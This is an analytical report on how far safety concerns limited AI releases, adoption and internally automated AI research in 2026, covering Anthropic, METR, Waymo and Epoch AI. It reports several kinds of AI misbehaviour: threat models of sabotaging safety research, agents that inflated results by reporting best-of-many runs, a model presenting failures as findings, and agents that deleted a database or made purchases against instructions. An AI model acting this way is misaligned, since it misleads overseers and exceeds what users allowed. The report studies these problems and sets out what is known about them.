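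Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rates the risk from misalignment as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The model was more capable than its predecessors and worked with less supervision. Anthropic had also found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It judged these errors tolerable for this model but not for much more capable ones.

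Misalignment seldom delays a release, partly because a model often has the most access and independence inside the company that built it. In its update, Anthropic considers six ways Mythos Preview could cause serious harm, including sabotaging safety research, planting hidden weaknesses in code and corrupting the training data of later models. Withholding the model from customers does little to prevent any of these. Companies worried about them have to restrict training or internal use, as OpenAI and Anthropic did later in 2026.

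Misuse is also easier to demonstrate than misalignment. Amazon's researchers could show officials a working jailbreak, and Anthropic could measure how often its new classifier stopped it. Nobody can show as easily that a model would sabotage research given the chance. The June order also focuses on misuse. Its threshold depends only on hacking ability, so a seriously misaligned model that was poor at hacking would not count as a covered frontier model.

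The first claim is therefore right about releases. But misalignment affects AI companies mostly in training and internal use, so looking only at releases understates how often it limits them.

### What a withheld model does inside the company

Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February, 15 weeks before Fable 5 went on sale. Anthropic says it used the model widely for research and development, model training, security and safeguards, in some settings without frequent human involvement. The model could do many tasks that would take a specialist hours or days, though not always reliably.

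It is less clear whether Mythos Preview made Anthropic's research much faster. The model improved on its predecessor by more than Anthropic's earlier trend predicted, but the company attributed this to factors other than AI doing the research. Claims from the first weeks of internal use that the model had produced large research gains did not hold up on closer examination, according to passages reproduced in *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*. The second claim is therefore right that a company has the opportunity to speed up its research with a model it withholds, but this case doesn't show a large effect.

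Withholding a model can also affect research indirectly. The company loses sales that could have paid for more chips, and it may move staff to work on safeguards, as Anthropic did before launching Fable 5. If those staff came from capability research, that research slows. But the company doesn't need chips to serve the model to the public, so it could use them for research. This may free up few chips, since most customers will go on using an older model.

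Rivals are more likely to lose out when a model is withheld. They can't train their own models on its output, and they may feel less pressure to release a competing model quickly. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI asked forecasters how the launch might speed up the race between developers. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce this effect. Withholding a model may therefore slow the field while extending its developer's lead.

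Of the cases here, only the June export controls restricted access inside the company, because they also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein warned that such a rule could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government, and that over time it would make it very hard for US companies to hire the foreign talent they depend on. Anthropic has not said how many researchers lost access or what work stopped, but the controls lasted less than three weeks.

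The executive order, by contrast, places no limit on internal use. A developer that gives the government 30 days to examine a model can use that model to build the next one during the review. If the review delays the release by a month, the developer's researchers get an extra month with a model that nobody outside the company can buy.

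## Delayed rollouts outside the AI companies

Once a model is on sale, its developer no longer decides how widely people use it. Customers can reject it or restrict what it does, and in a few industries a regulator can stop the service. Statistical offices have started asking firms why they don't use AI. Many cite worries about privacy, security and the law, but more say they have no use for AI or lack the skills.

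### What firms say

About 117,000 US businesses, only around 10% of those asked, answered the Census Bureau's questions on AI between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. About 18% of firms were using AI. The bureau asked firms with no plans to use it in the next six months why not, and let them choose several reasons. In North Carolina, where AI use is close to the national average, 63% of these firms said AI was not applicable to their business and 22% cited privacy or security, according to Smith (2026) in *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using AI*. Since 56% of the state's firms had no plans to use AI, about 12% of all firms there cited privacy or security.

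In 2025, Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, asked firms with at least ten employees that had considered AI but were not using it why they had decided against it. About 70% cited a lack of expertise, 54% unclear legal consequences and 53% data protection, while 18% said AI was not useful to them. These figures are from *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, by the AI Council at BCCI, an advisory body to Bulgaria's chamber of commerce.

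Those percentages apply only to the 11% of EU firms that had considered AI and not used it. Another 20% were using it, which leaves about 69% that had never considered it. Data protection can therefore have kept at most about 6% of all EU firms from using AI, and some of those would have stayed away for other reasons.

In Britain, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Adoption Research* is based on telephone interviews with 3,500 firms between February and May 2025. The most common barriers were a lack of any identified need (71%) and limited skills (60%), according to Aktagon's *UK AI Adoption Research* (2026). Fewer firms named ethical concerns, but 80% of those that did called them a significant barrier. Most businesses told the department that their doubts about trusting AI had not prevented or delayed its use. The Next Web's *UK businesses have tripled their AI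 adoption* reports from official figures that, by June 2026, 35% of British firms with ten or more employees were using AI and 41% reported no barriers. In 2026, the OECD surveyed more than 2,000 small firms in 12 countries, without a representative sample, and found that a lack of time, maintenance costs and skills gaps held back their use of digital tools.

Safety ranks higher in some private surveys. In a YouGov survey reported by DIGIT, about half of small British firms with no plans to use AI named privacy and security as reasons. For AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions, Fortune (2025) reports a *Harvard Business Review* survey in which 31% of respondents named cybersecurity and privacy as a main challenge and 23% named output quality. In *Reported challenges in adopting agentic AI, % of respondents*, talent gaps rank slightly ahead of security and reliability.

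| Survey and group counted | Safety-related reasons | Cost | Skills or knowledge | No need or no value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau: North Carolina firms not planning to use AI | Privacy or security 22%; technology not mature 13% | 7% | Knowledge 22%; skilled staff 6% | 63% |
| Eurostat: all EU firms with 50–249 employees | Data protection 8%; legal uncertainty 8%; ethics 3% | 6% | 11% | 2% |
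| YouGov: small UK firms not planning to use AI | Privacy and security 49%; ethics 19% | – | – | 30% |
| *Reported challenges*: AI agents | Security, reliability or hallucinations 26%; regulation, privacy or compliance 24% | – | 31% | 18% |

The Eurostat row comes from *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026). The row's percentages are low because they are shares of all firms of that size, including those that use AI.

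### Why a stated reason is weak evidence

These answers depend heavily on how much experience the firm has with AI. A firm that has never looked into AI will probably say it has no use for it, while one that has tried it will have run into the legal and technical problems. Markeviciute's figures fit this pattern. Denmark and Finland usually lead in using AI, and their medium-sized firms were among the most likely to name a lack of expertise.

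Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared the obstacles firms named with how much AI they used, across 24 industries in 15 EU countries. The share of firms using at least three kinds of AI technology rose from around 3% in 2021 to about 15% in 2025, and firms named most obstacles more often over the same years. If the obstacles had been decisive, firms would probably have named them less often as use spread.

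The researchers then tested which obstacles were associated with lower AI use. In 2025, the main one was a mismatch between AI and the firm, such as missing skills, poor data or incompatible systems. A rise of one standard deviation in these obstacles was associated with a fall of 0.27 standard deviations in the share of firms using at least three technologies. Worries about privacy, ethics and the law had no clear relationship with use after accounting for the other obstacles. From 2021 to 2024, however, those worries were associated with lower use, while mismatches were not. Cette and colleagues suggest that such worries held firms back while AI was new, and that skills and data became the main constraint later. They caution that these links may not be causal, because using more AI can make a firm notice that it lacks skills. Industries that report one kind of obstacle also tend to report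 the others, which makes their effects hard to separate.

TechInformed reports that a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper found that early adopters' stated reasons for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries.

The surveys could also understate the effect of safety. A firm that says it lacks expertise may mean that nobody on its staff could tell when the AI was wrong, which is a safety shortfall. The published answers also group together concerns that differ in their relevance to this question. A worry about customers' data has little to do with misalignment, and none of these surveys lists misalignment as a possible reason.

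### Firms that use agents but restrict them

Firms often respond to unreliable AI by using it under tight limits, which a question about whether they use AI would miss. Of the British firms using AI in 2025, 84% had people check or contribute to its output, and 67% did so to a significant extent. Only 7% of the firms using AI used agents. Firms were also more likely to face significant barriers with agents (32%) than with text generation (18%).

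*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) has the most detail on those limits. The study surveyed 306 practitioners and followed 20 cases in depth, according to *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026). When developing agents, 38% of respondents gave top priority to core technical performance, which covers reliability, robustness and the ability to handle more work, while 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance. Sixty-eight percent let their agents take at most ten steps before a person intervened.

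Some teams gave their agents read-only access. One agent investigates faults in a running computer service and writes a report for an engineer, but can't change anything. Other teams ran automatic checks on an agent's changes before they took effect, or let only their own employees use the agents, because employees would notice mistakes sooner. This is better evidence than the adoption surveys, because the practitioners described what they had built as well as what worried them. It fits the argument from usefulness, because teams still found an unreliable agent worth using once they had reduced the harm a failure could cause.

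Agents have improved since then, but in February the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still judged even the leading ones unreliable enough to "hamper deployment in many contexts". Strict regulation has not kept them out of finance. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) reports that 20,000 employees of the US bank BNY are building agents, and that the payments company Stripe merges more than 1,300 code changes each week that were written by agents and reviewed by humans. Each firm still decides what its agents may do, and the paper proposes a common standard.

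### Waymo and the freeways

Cause and effect are easier to see with driverless cars, because US regulators publish recalls and permit decisions. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. It stopped them in May 2026 after several cars drove into sections closed for construction, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. The Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* adds that the company was updating its software to deal with flooded roads, and that its service on ordinary streets continued.

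In July Waymo filed a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), covering up to 3,871 vehicles by NHTSA's count. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two faults in the software, which could fail to recognise a construction zone, or could enter one because it gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard. Waymo did not yet have a remedy, so it restricted freeway driving. It later returned to freeways, starting in Phoenix.

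On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles changed Waymo's permit to bar its driverless cars from freeways. Potter reports that the cars had repeatedly entered active work zones, and that a widely shared video showed one trying to pass police who were holding back traffic (*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The department called this an "imminent hazard" (Kelety 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The restriction lasts until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in other states too. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

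The city service, which gives more than half a million rides a week, continued, though it has also had faults. The July recall was Waymo's sixth, and earlier ones concerned flooded roads, stopped school buses and collisions with gates and utility poles, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. Federal investigators were also looking into a January incident in which a child was struck near a school. Even so, in August the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved Waymo's passenger safety plan for a larger service area and a new type of vehicle.

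Waymo's cars seem to be much safer than human drivers on average. In the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, they had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November. Waymo also says nobody was hurt in the incidents that led to the ban.

The ban is compatible with that record, because cars that are safer on average can still be dangerous on a minority of trips. Suppose that people have injury crashes at the same rate on all roads, and that the cars drove 5% of their miles on freeways and had injury crashes there at twice the human rate (both figures are invented). The cars would still have 82% fewer injury crashes overall if they had about 92% fewer everywhere else. A rare but severe danger also takes a long time to show up in injury figures, because a car can drive through a closed work zone many times without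 hitting anyone and then kill several road workers at once.

The ban may still have been a mistake. If Waymo's cars were safer than human drivers on freeways overall, despite the construction zones, then sending passengers back to them will cause some injuries. Determining whether the cars were safer would require crash figures for freeways alone.

Either way, the ban is stronger evidence of a limit than any of the training halts at OpenAI and Anthropic. A public body stopped part of a running service for a stated safety reason, so the evidence doesn't depend on the company's own account. But it is evidence only about deployment, because the ban didn't stop Waymo from improving its software and gave it a strong reason to fix this fault.

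### Chatbots and personal agents

Chatbots have faced no comparable limit. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, and Alphabet said in October that its Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users. Safety worries do keep some people away. Nearly half of the workers who don't use AI have ethical objections or concerns about privacy and security, according to Gallup figures in Jones (2026), *Why your employees aren’t using AI*. But too few people have stayed away to prevent very rapid growth.

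People have also adopted AI faster than their employers. By November 2025, about 41% of US workers used generative AI for work and about half of the population used it outside work, according to the Federal Reserve (2026), compared with 18% of firms in the Census survey. Part of the gap arises because the survey counts small and large firms equally. Weighting firms by employment raises the share to 32%, according to the abstract of *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which also notes that workers sometimes use AI where the firm has not formally adopted it. A firm's decision to delay adoption may therefore limit its workers' use of AI less than its managers think.

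The faults of AI agents were publicly known. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes how an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and how OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. In September 2026, the month of its second training pause, OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots, which can send email and make purchases through a user's accounts. On 2 December, it opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up the company's rival agent, Muse, within a month and a half.

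The most important difference between Waymo and chatbots is probably that Waymo needs a permit to operate and chatbots don't. California could stop Waymo's freeway rides by changing one document, whereas the US government had to stretch export controls to get Fable 5 off the market. Waymo's failures also happened in public, on a known road and sometimes on video. When a chatbot gives someone bad advice, often nobody else sees it, and the user may not realise it was bad.

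Who is at risk also matters. Road workers never agreed to share a lane with a driverless car, whereas someone who connects an agent to an email account has accepted some risk, even if the people who receive the emails have not. Freeway driving was also easy to separate from the rest of Waymo's service, because the company owns all the cars and could take them off freeways without giving up its city business. A fault that can turn up in any conversation is harder to isolate, so a regulator may have to choose between tolerating it and stopping the whole product.

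AI research inside a company is more like the chatbot than the car in most of these respects, because it needs no permit and its failures mostly happen out of public view.

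## How far AI research was automated despite the shortfalls

AI companies automated much of their research in 2026 even though they had not fixed the safety problems that caused that year's halts. The best evidence is METR's November assessment of Anthropic. METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. Figures on AI-written code, tests of public models and data from OpenAI's pretraining also suggest fast progress, though each measures something different.

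### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They also reviewed employee surveys (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). They had scores for unreleased models but did not try the models themselves. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

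METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises a company's redactions.

METR chose its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove non-public information from the published version. The redactions included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check.

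### From benchmark scores to a rate of progress

The published part of METR's case relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI designed the ECI to combine results from many benchmarks into one score. A single benchmark is useful only for a while, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. The ECI estimates both how hard each benchmark is and how able each model is, which puts old and new models on one scale.

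METR dated each model, and for those that Anthropic never released, it could use the date when most employees got access. It found that AECI scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, which means Anthropic had made nearly two years of progress, at the old pace, in one year.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8 times, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Capability has no natural unit, so the estimated speedup also depends on how far apart the index places easy and hard tasks. Placing the hardest tasks further up the scale makes recent gains look bigger. When METR varied its assumptions about difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the scores alone can't establish whether the pace doubled or barely changed.

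The speedup also depends on whose models METR includes, and it is only 1.4 times with models from all developers. METR suggests this could be because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic's progress was also fairly slow for a period before late 2025, which would make the later rise look steeper.

The unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting speedup. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue for a single jump with Mythos Preview and no other change of pace. Including the newest internal models makes that argument much harder to defend and raises the estimated speedup from 1.7 times, the figure in an earlier Anthropic report, to about 1.9 times.

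METR combined the scores with the evidence it could not publish, and most of its team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, where a grader can tell whether the answer is right, and METR is unsure how far it extends to other work.

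Anthropic had already estimated nearly the same figure. In August, its public risk report put the speedup from AI at less than two times. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident in its assessment because its models were nearing the top scores on its most concrete tests. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

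### How much of the speedup came from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If the pace of progress doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one, so AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. If the pace instead rose by a factor of 1.3 or 3, the same share implies that AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.2 or 2.1, respectively.

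The researchers disagreed about what caused the acceleration. One told METR that the team used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that it now tried far more experiments. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Another, simpler explanation is that Anthropic may have started large-scale RL for reasoning later than OpenAI did. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration, on three of its four measures, at about the time that companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Companies were also using more RL at the time. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a blogger's running page of short posts, argued after METR's report that this earlier acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's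 models showed no speedup in 2024, then one of about the same size in late 2025, so each company doubled its pace once and the field did not quadruple its pace.

By nostalgebraist's account, OpenAI's faster pace began before AI agents could do much research, and it also lasted. This weakens a reply METR could make, that AI explains why the faster pace has lasted, whatever started it. METR may have evidence against the alternative explanation in the material Anthropic redacted. On the published evidence, that explanation remains plausible, and if it is right, AI contributed less to the acceleration than METR thinks.

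METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". By METR's account, people stayed in charge of that work mainly because the models weren't capable enough, which making them safer would not have changed.

### AI-written code and researchers' own estimates

In June, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The company said the figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Some of the code also did work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years.

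Kwa tried to work out what eight times as much code means for research. In a standard economic model, if researchers spent a share *β* of their time coding before AI, and their code output has since grown by a factor *M*, their research output has grown by a factor of

*M*^*β*.

If Anthropic's staff spent half their time coding, eight times as much code gives about 2.8 times as much research. This estimate changes little if other work can replace coding more or less easily than the model assumes, but it depends on a line of the new code being worth as much as a line of the old. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If AI lengthened Anthropic's code by the same factor, the company's real output of code grew about 4.4 times, and Kwa's estimate falls to around twice as much research. Kwa's best guess is about 2.5 times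 as much.

Part of Kwa's analysis also assumes that AI speeds up high-stakes code much less than low-stakes code. The argument from usefulness implies the same pattern, because companies have more reason to check work that could do a lot of damage. But Kwa assumed the pattern because it seemed realistic, without measuring it, so it isn't evidence that distrust slowed anyone down.

Staff surveys give a wide range of answers:

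| Estimate | Period | What it measures | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa's model | Second quarter of 2026 | Research output per person, from lines of code | About 2.5 times |
| Anthropic's poll of 130 research staff | March 2026 | Output compared with having no AI | About 4 times |
| METR's survey of AI users | Early 2026 | Value of work | 1.4 to 2 times |
| The same survey | Early 2026 | Speed of work | 3 times |
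| Anthropic's informal Slack polls | October 2026 | Staff's speed at their own work | About 12 times |

Anthropic expected the true figure in March to be somewhat below its staff's estimate. METR (2026) gives reasons to doubt the size of the answers in its own survey, and treats the Slack polls, in which staff voted with emoji, as very loose evidence. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had also objected to the small sample and framing of an earlier Anthropic survey, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

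People can even be wrong about whether AI speeds them up. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers took about 20% longer with AI but thought it had made them about 20% faster. METR started a larger trial that August, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) calls its results unreliable. More and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, so the trial probably lost many of those who gained most from AI and understated the speedup. Their refusal also suggests that distrust wasn't keeping these developers from using AI.

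A rough calculation by Cotra suggests that a twelvefold speedup for each researcher could be consistent with the company moving only twice as fast. Capability grows through more computing power and better algorithms. If each normally contributes half the growth and computing power keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery without extra computing power takes nine times as much work. Cotra then allows for new ideas becoming harder to find and guesses that researchers are working about ten times as fast.

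This calculation starts from METR's doubling and assumes that AI caused it, so it can't confirm that the doubling happened or that AI was the cause. Kwa uses a different rule, suggested by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, under which researchers would need to work only about 3.5 times as fast to double the overall pace. Under that rule, Kwa's figure of 2.5 times would make research and development as a whole about 1.7 times as fast. Both calculations show how much a company can automate before its overall pace doubles.

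### Tests of public models

METR published a wider update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It found that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Because METR tested public models, the results are independent of Anthropic's internal data, but they miss models that companies are using and have not released.

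It is hard to measure how fast the best models are improving when they pass almost every task in a test, and this problem had been growing for some time. Models' time horizons doubled about every seven months, and later about every four, according to Anthropic's June figures. Claude Opus 3 could do tasks that take a person about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks two years later. METR could say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, because it was running out of long enough tasks.

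### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI has not published an assessment like METR's, but *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports an internal measure of how well the company's models predict text after pretraining. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is left with when it predicts the next piece of text. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and lower values of both mean better predictions.

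*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from the company's own codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February, roughly seven times as fast.

A ratio this large partly reflects how slow the earlier progress was. On LessWrong, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then succeeded in about March 2026 with a model called Spud. Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described Spud as two years of research arriving at once. OpenAI could then apply its stored-up improvements and unused computing power in quick succession. This would bend the curve sharply without any help from AI, and gw thinks METR should have listed it as a possible explanation. The argument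 resembles nostalgebraist's point about Anthropic, that a slow period makes the later pace look more dramatic.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that loss broke its trend, while the broader capability measures ECI and MCI, an index that METR uses, did not. On 5 December, METR suggested that this mismatch could be explained by differences in how well models use extra output, such as longer reasoning, but it presented this as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note. A sevenfold faster fall in loss therefore does not mean that OpenAI's models were becoming more capable seven times as fast.

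Loss also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a difference due largely to RL. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability still rose about half as fast as it did at the frontier of such models. Ivanov doesn't know whether this holds for the leading companies' closed models.

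Anthropic released its own loss curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but stresses that it does not depend on RL. Most of the training that OpenAI and Anthropic are known to have halted over the summer was RL, and pausing RL could delay a more capable model without changing the loss of the models already pretrained.

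### Did safety slow the research?

Anthropic's progress sped up in a year when it froze its training environments for a month and paused some reinforcement learning for several weeks. OpenAI's loss began to fall faster months before its own pauses. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR was still collecting data on 12 September, when Amodei called on the industry to slow down. Anthropic's safety work that year did not prevent its research from accelerating.

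METR's estimate is too imprecise to show how much the halts slowed Anthropic's progress. If they had stopped all progress for two months, which is far more than they did, the company would have made the year's measured progress in the other ten. Its pace without the halts would then have been 2.4 times the old one instead of 2, which is well within the range of 1.3 to 3 that would not have surprised METR. The August pause also came late in the period, so much of its effect would appear in models that Anthropic finished after METR had left.

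Comparing two periods also misses any slowdown common to both. If checking AI's work had taken a fifth of researchers' effort both before and after October 2025, it could have slowed research equally in both periods, and the pace would still have doubled. Only a growing burden would reduce the measured speedup. Safety work probably did grow in 2026, when Anthropic moved staff to it and both companies added monitoring, so the doubling may understate how much research would have sped up without that growth.

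Bot Mutiny's detailed summary of METR's assessment mentions no slowdown from safety measures, monitoring or distrust of AI's work, and neither do the main conclusions that Mowshowitz and Lorica report. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If safety problems had been seriously holding researchers back, one might expect METR to have heard about it in 15 interviews. But Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks, so the lack of any mention in the published findings is weak evidence that safety problems weren't a serious obstacle.

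The finding is better evidence about whether computing power limits research than about whether safety does. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) argues that extra research labour has already roughly doubled the pace of research without being held back by a shortage of computing power for experiments. That rules out the strongest claims about such a shortage, though Davidson thinks it could still slow research later. Safety limits are harder to predict from this kind of evidence because a company can impose one at any time. Less than four weeks after METR published its assessment, Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining its next model.

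Records of how Anthropic divides its computing power would help most. METR had planned to check the split between capability and safety research, but Anthropic dropped that check before METR had reached a conclusion. Under Greenblatt's rule, moving a tenth of both staff and computing power from capability research to safety would slow capability research by about 10%. A slowdown of that size would matter to a company in a close race, but it would be too small to detect given the uncertainty in METR's estimate. Anthropic proposes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to report regularly on its use of computing power, how much research AI does, and how well people oversee its agents. It plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

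How often staff step in is the closest thing to a measure of their distrust. Anthropic reported in June that its employees had corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often over the previous year. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks had risen by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. These figures suggest that supervising AI took less effort even as companies gave it harder work. However, another copy of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, partly by whether the user had needed to correct anything. If staff stopped reading the work closely, they would also correct it less, so the measured success rate would rise even if Claude made just as many mistakes.

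## Studies of how far AI work can be trusted without checking

Anthropic's staff now correct Claude less often, which is safe only if the work they leave uncorrected is sound. In several studies from 2025 and 2026, people checked AI systems' work closely and found many failures. Most seem to have come from a lack of skill, but in some cases the model apparently knew that its report was misleading.

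A model that reports its failures as successes forces people to check everything it hands in, including the good work, whereas a model that admits failure wastes only the failed attempt. Suppose an AI system succeeds at five out of ten eight-hour tasks (these figures are invented). If it always admits failure, it saves 40 hours. If it claims success every time, it saves 20 hours when checking takes two hours per task, and nothing when checking takes four. In the hand-over formula, dishonesty raises both the time spent checking and the chance that a failure goes unnoticed. More capable models should fail less often for lack of skill, but they won't necessarily be more honest about the failures that remain.

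### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI tests models on the work its own employees do. In the October 2026 round, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch graded the results by hand against a list of things an employee's work would have to get right. A score of 100% means Epoch would be happy to automate the task. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

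Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gives Epoch's November results for six newer models. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor when analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Models with similar benchmark scores can therefore differ a lot in how much repair their work needs.

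A model that scores 65% may save less than 65% of the work, because someone still has to find and fix the faults, and the model may have met mainly the easier requirements. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or revised each of these outputs if an employee had submitted it.

The faults look mostly like a lack of skill. In the November research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. In a pilot experiment in October, GPT-6 Astra gave other models too little room to write their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Nothing in Epoch's account suggests that this was deliberate. But the write-up alone would have misled a reader as badly as a lie, so honest mistakes can also make checking necessary.

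The models also preferred their own output to better human work. This is a problem for any company that hopes to have AI check work, because a reviewer with that preference would approve flawed AI work and might even replace good human work with it.

Lack of skill is becoming less of a limit on some tasks. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Results on paid freelance projects are also improving quickly. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges found Fable 5's work at least as good as a professional's on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the freelance test came out.

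Epoch's test has few tasks, and they all come from one research organisation. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, and ranked them differently. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. The 17-point gap may therefore reflect Epoch's kind of work more than a general difference between the two models.

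### Agents that inflated their results

Epoch found clearer signs of misconduct in a separate test, InnovationEval, which measures whether AI can do a whole research project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first task. Epoch gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each, cut them off from the internet and asked them to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. It compared their results with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen, in which an AI system teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

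Neither Sol nor Fable 5 had the skill to come close to matching the published method. By a generous measure, Sol's method achieved 35% of the published method's gains. This fell to 15% after Epoch accounted for slower training and excluded gains that broke the task's rules. Fable 5's method did not help.

Both models then made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. If scores are normally distributed, the best of ten runs will typically be about one and a half standard deviations above the average. Reporting only the best run can therefore show an improvement where none exists.

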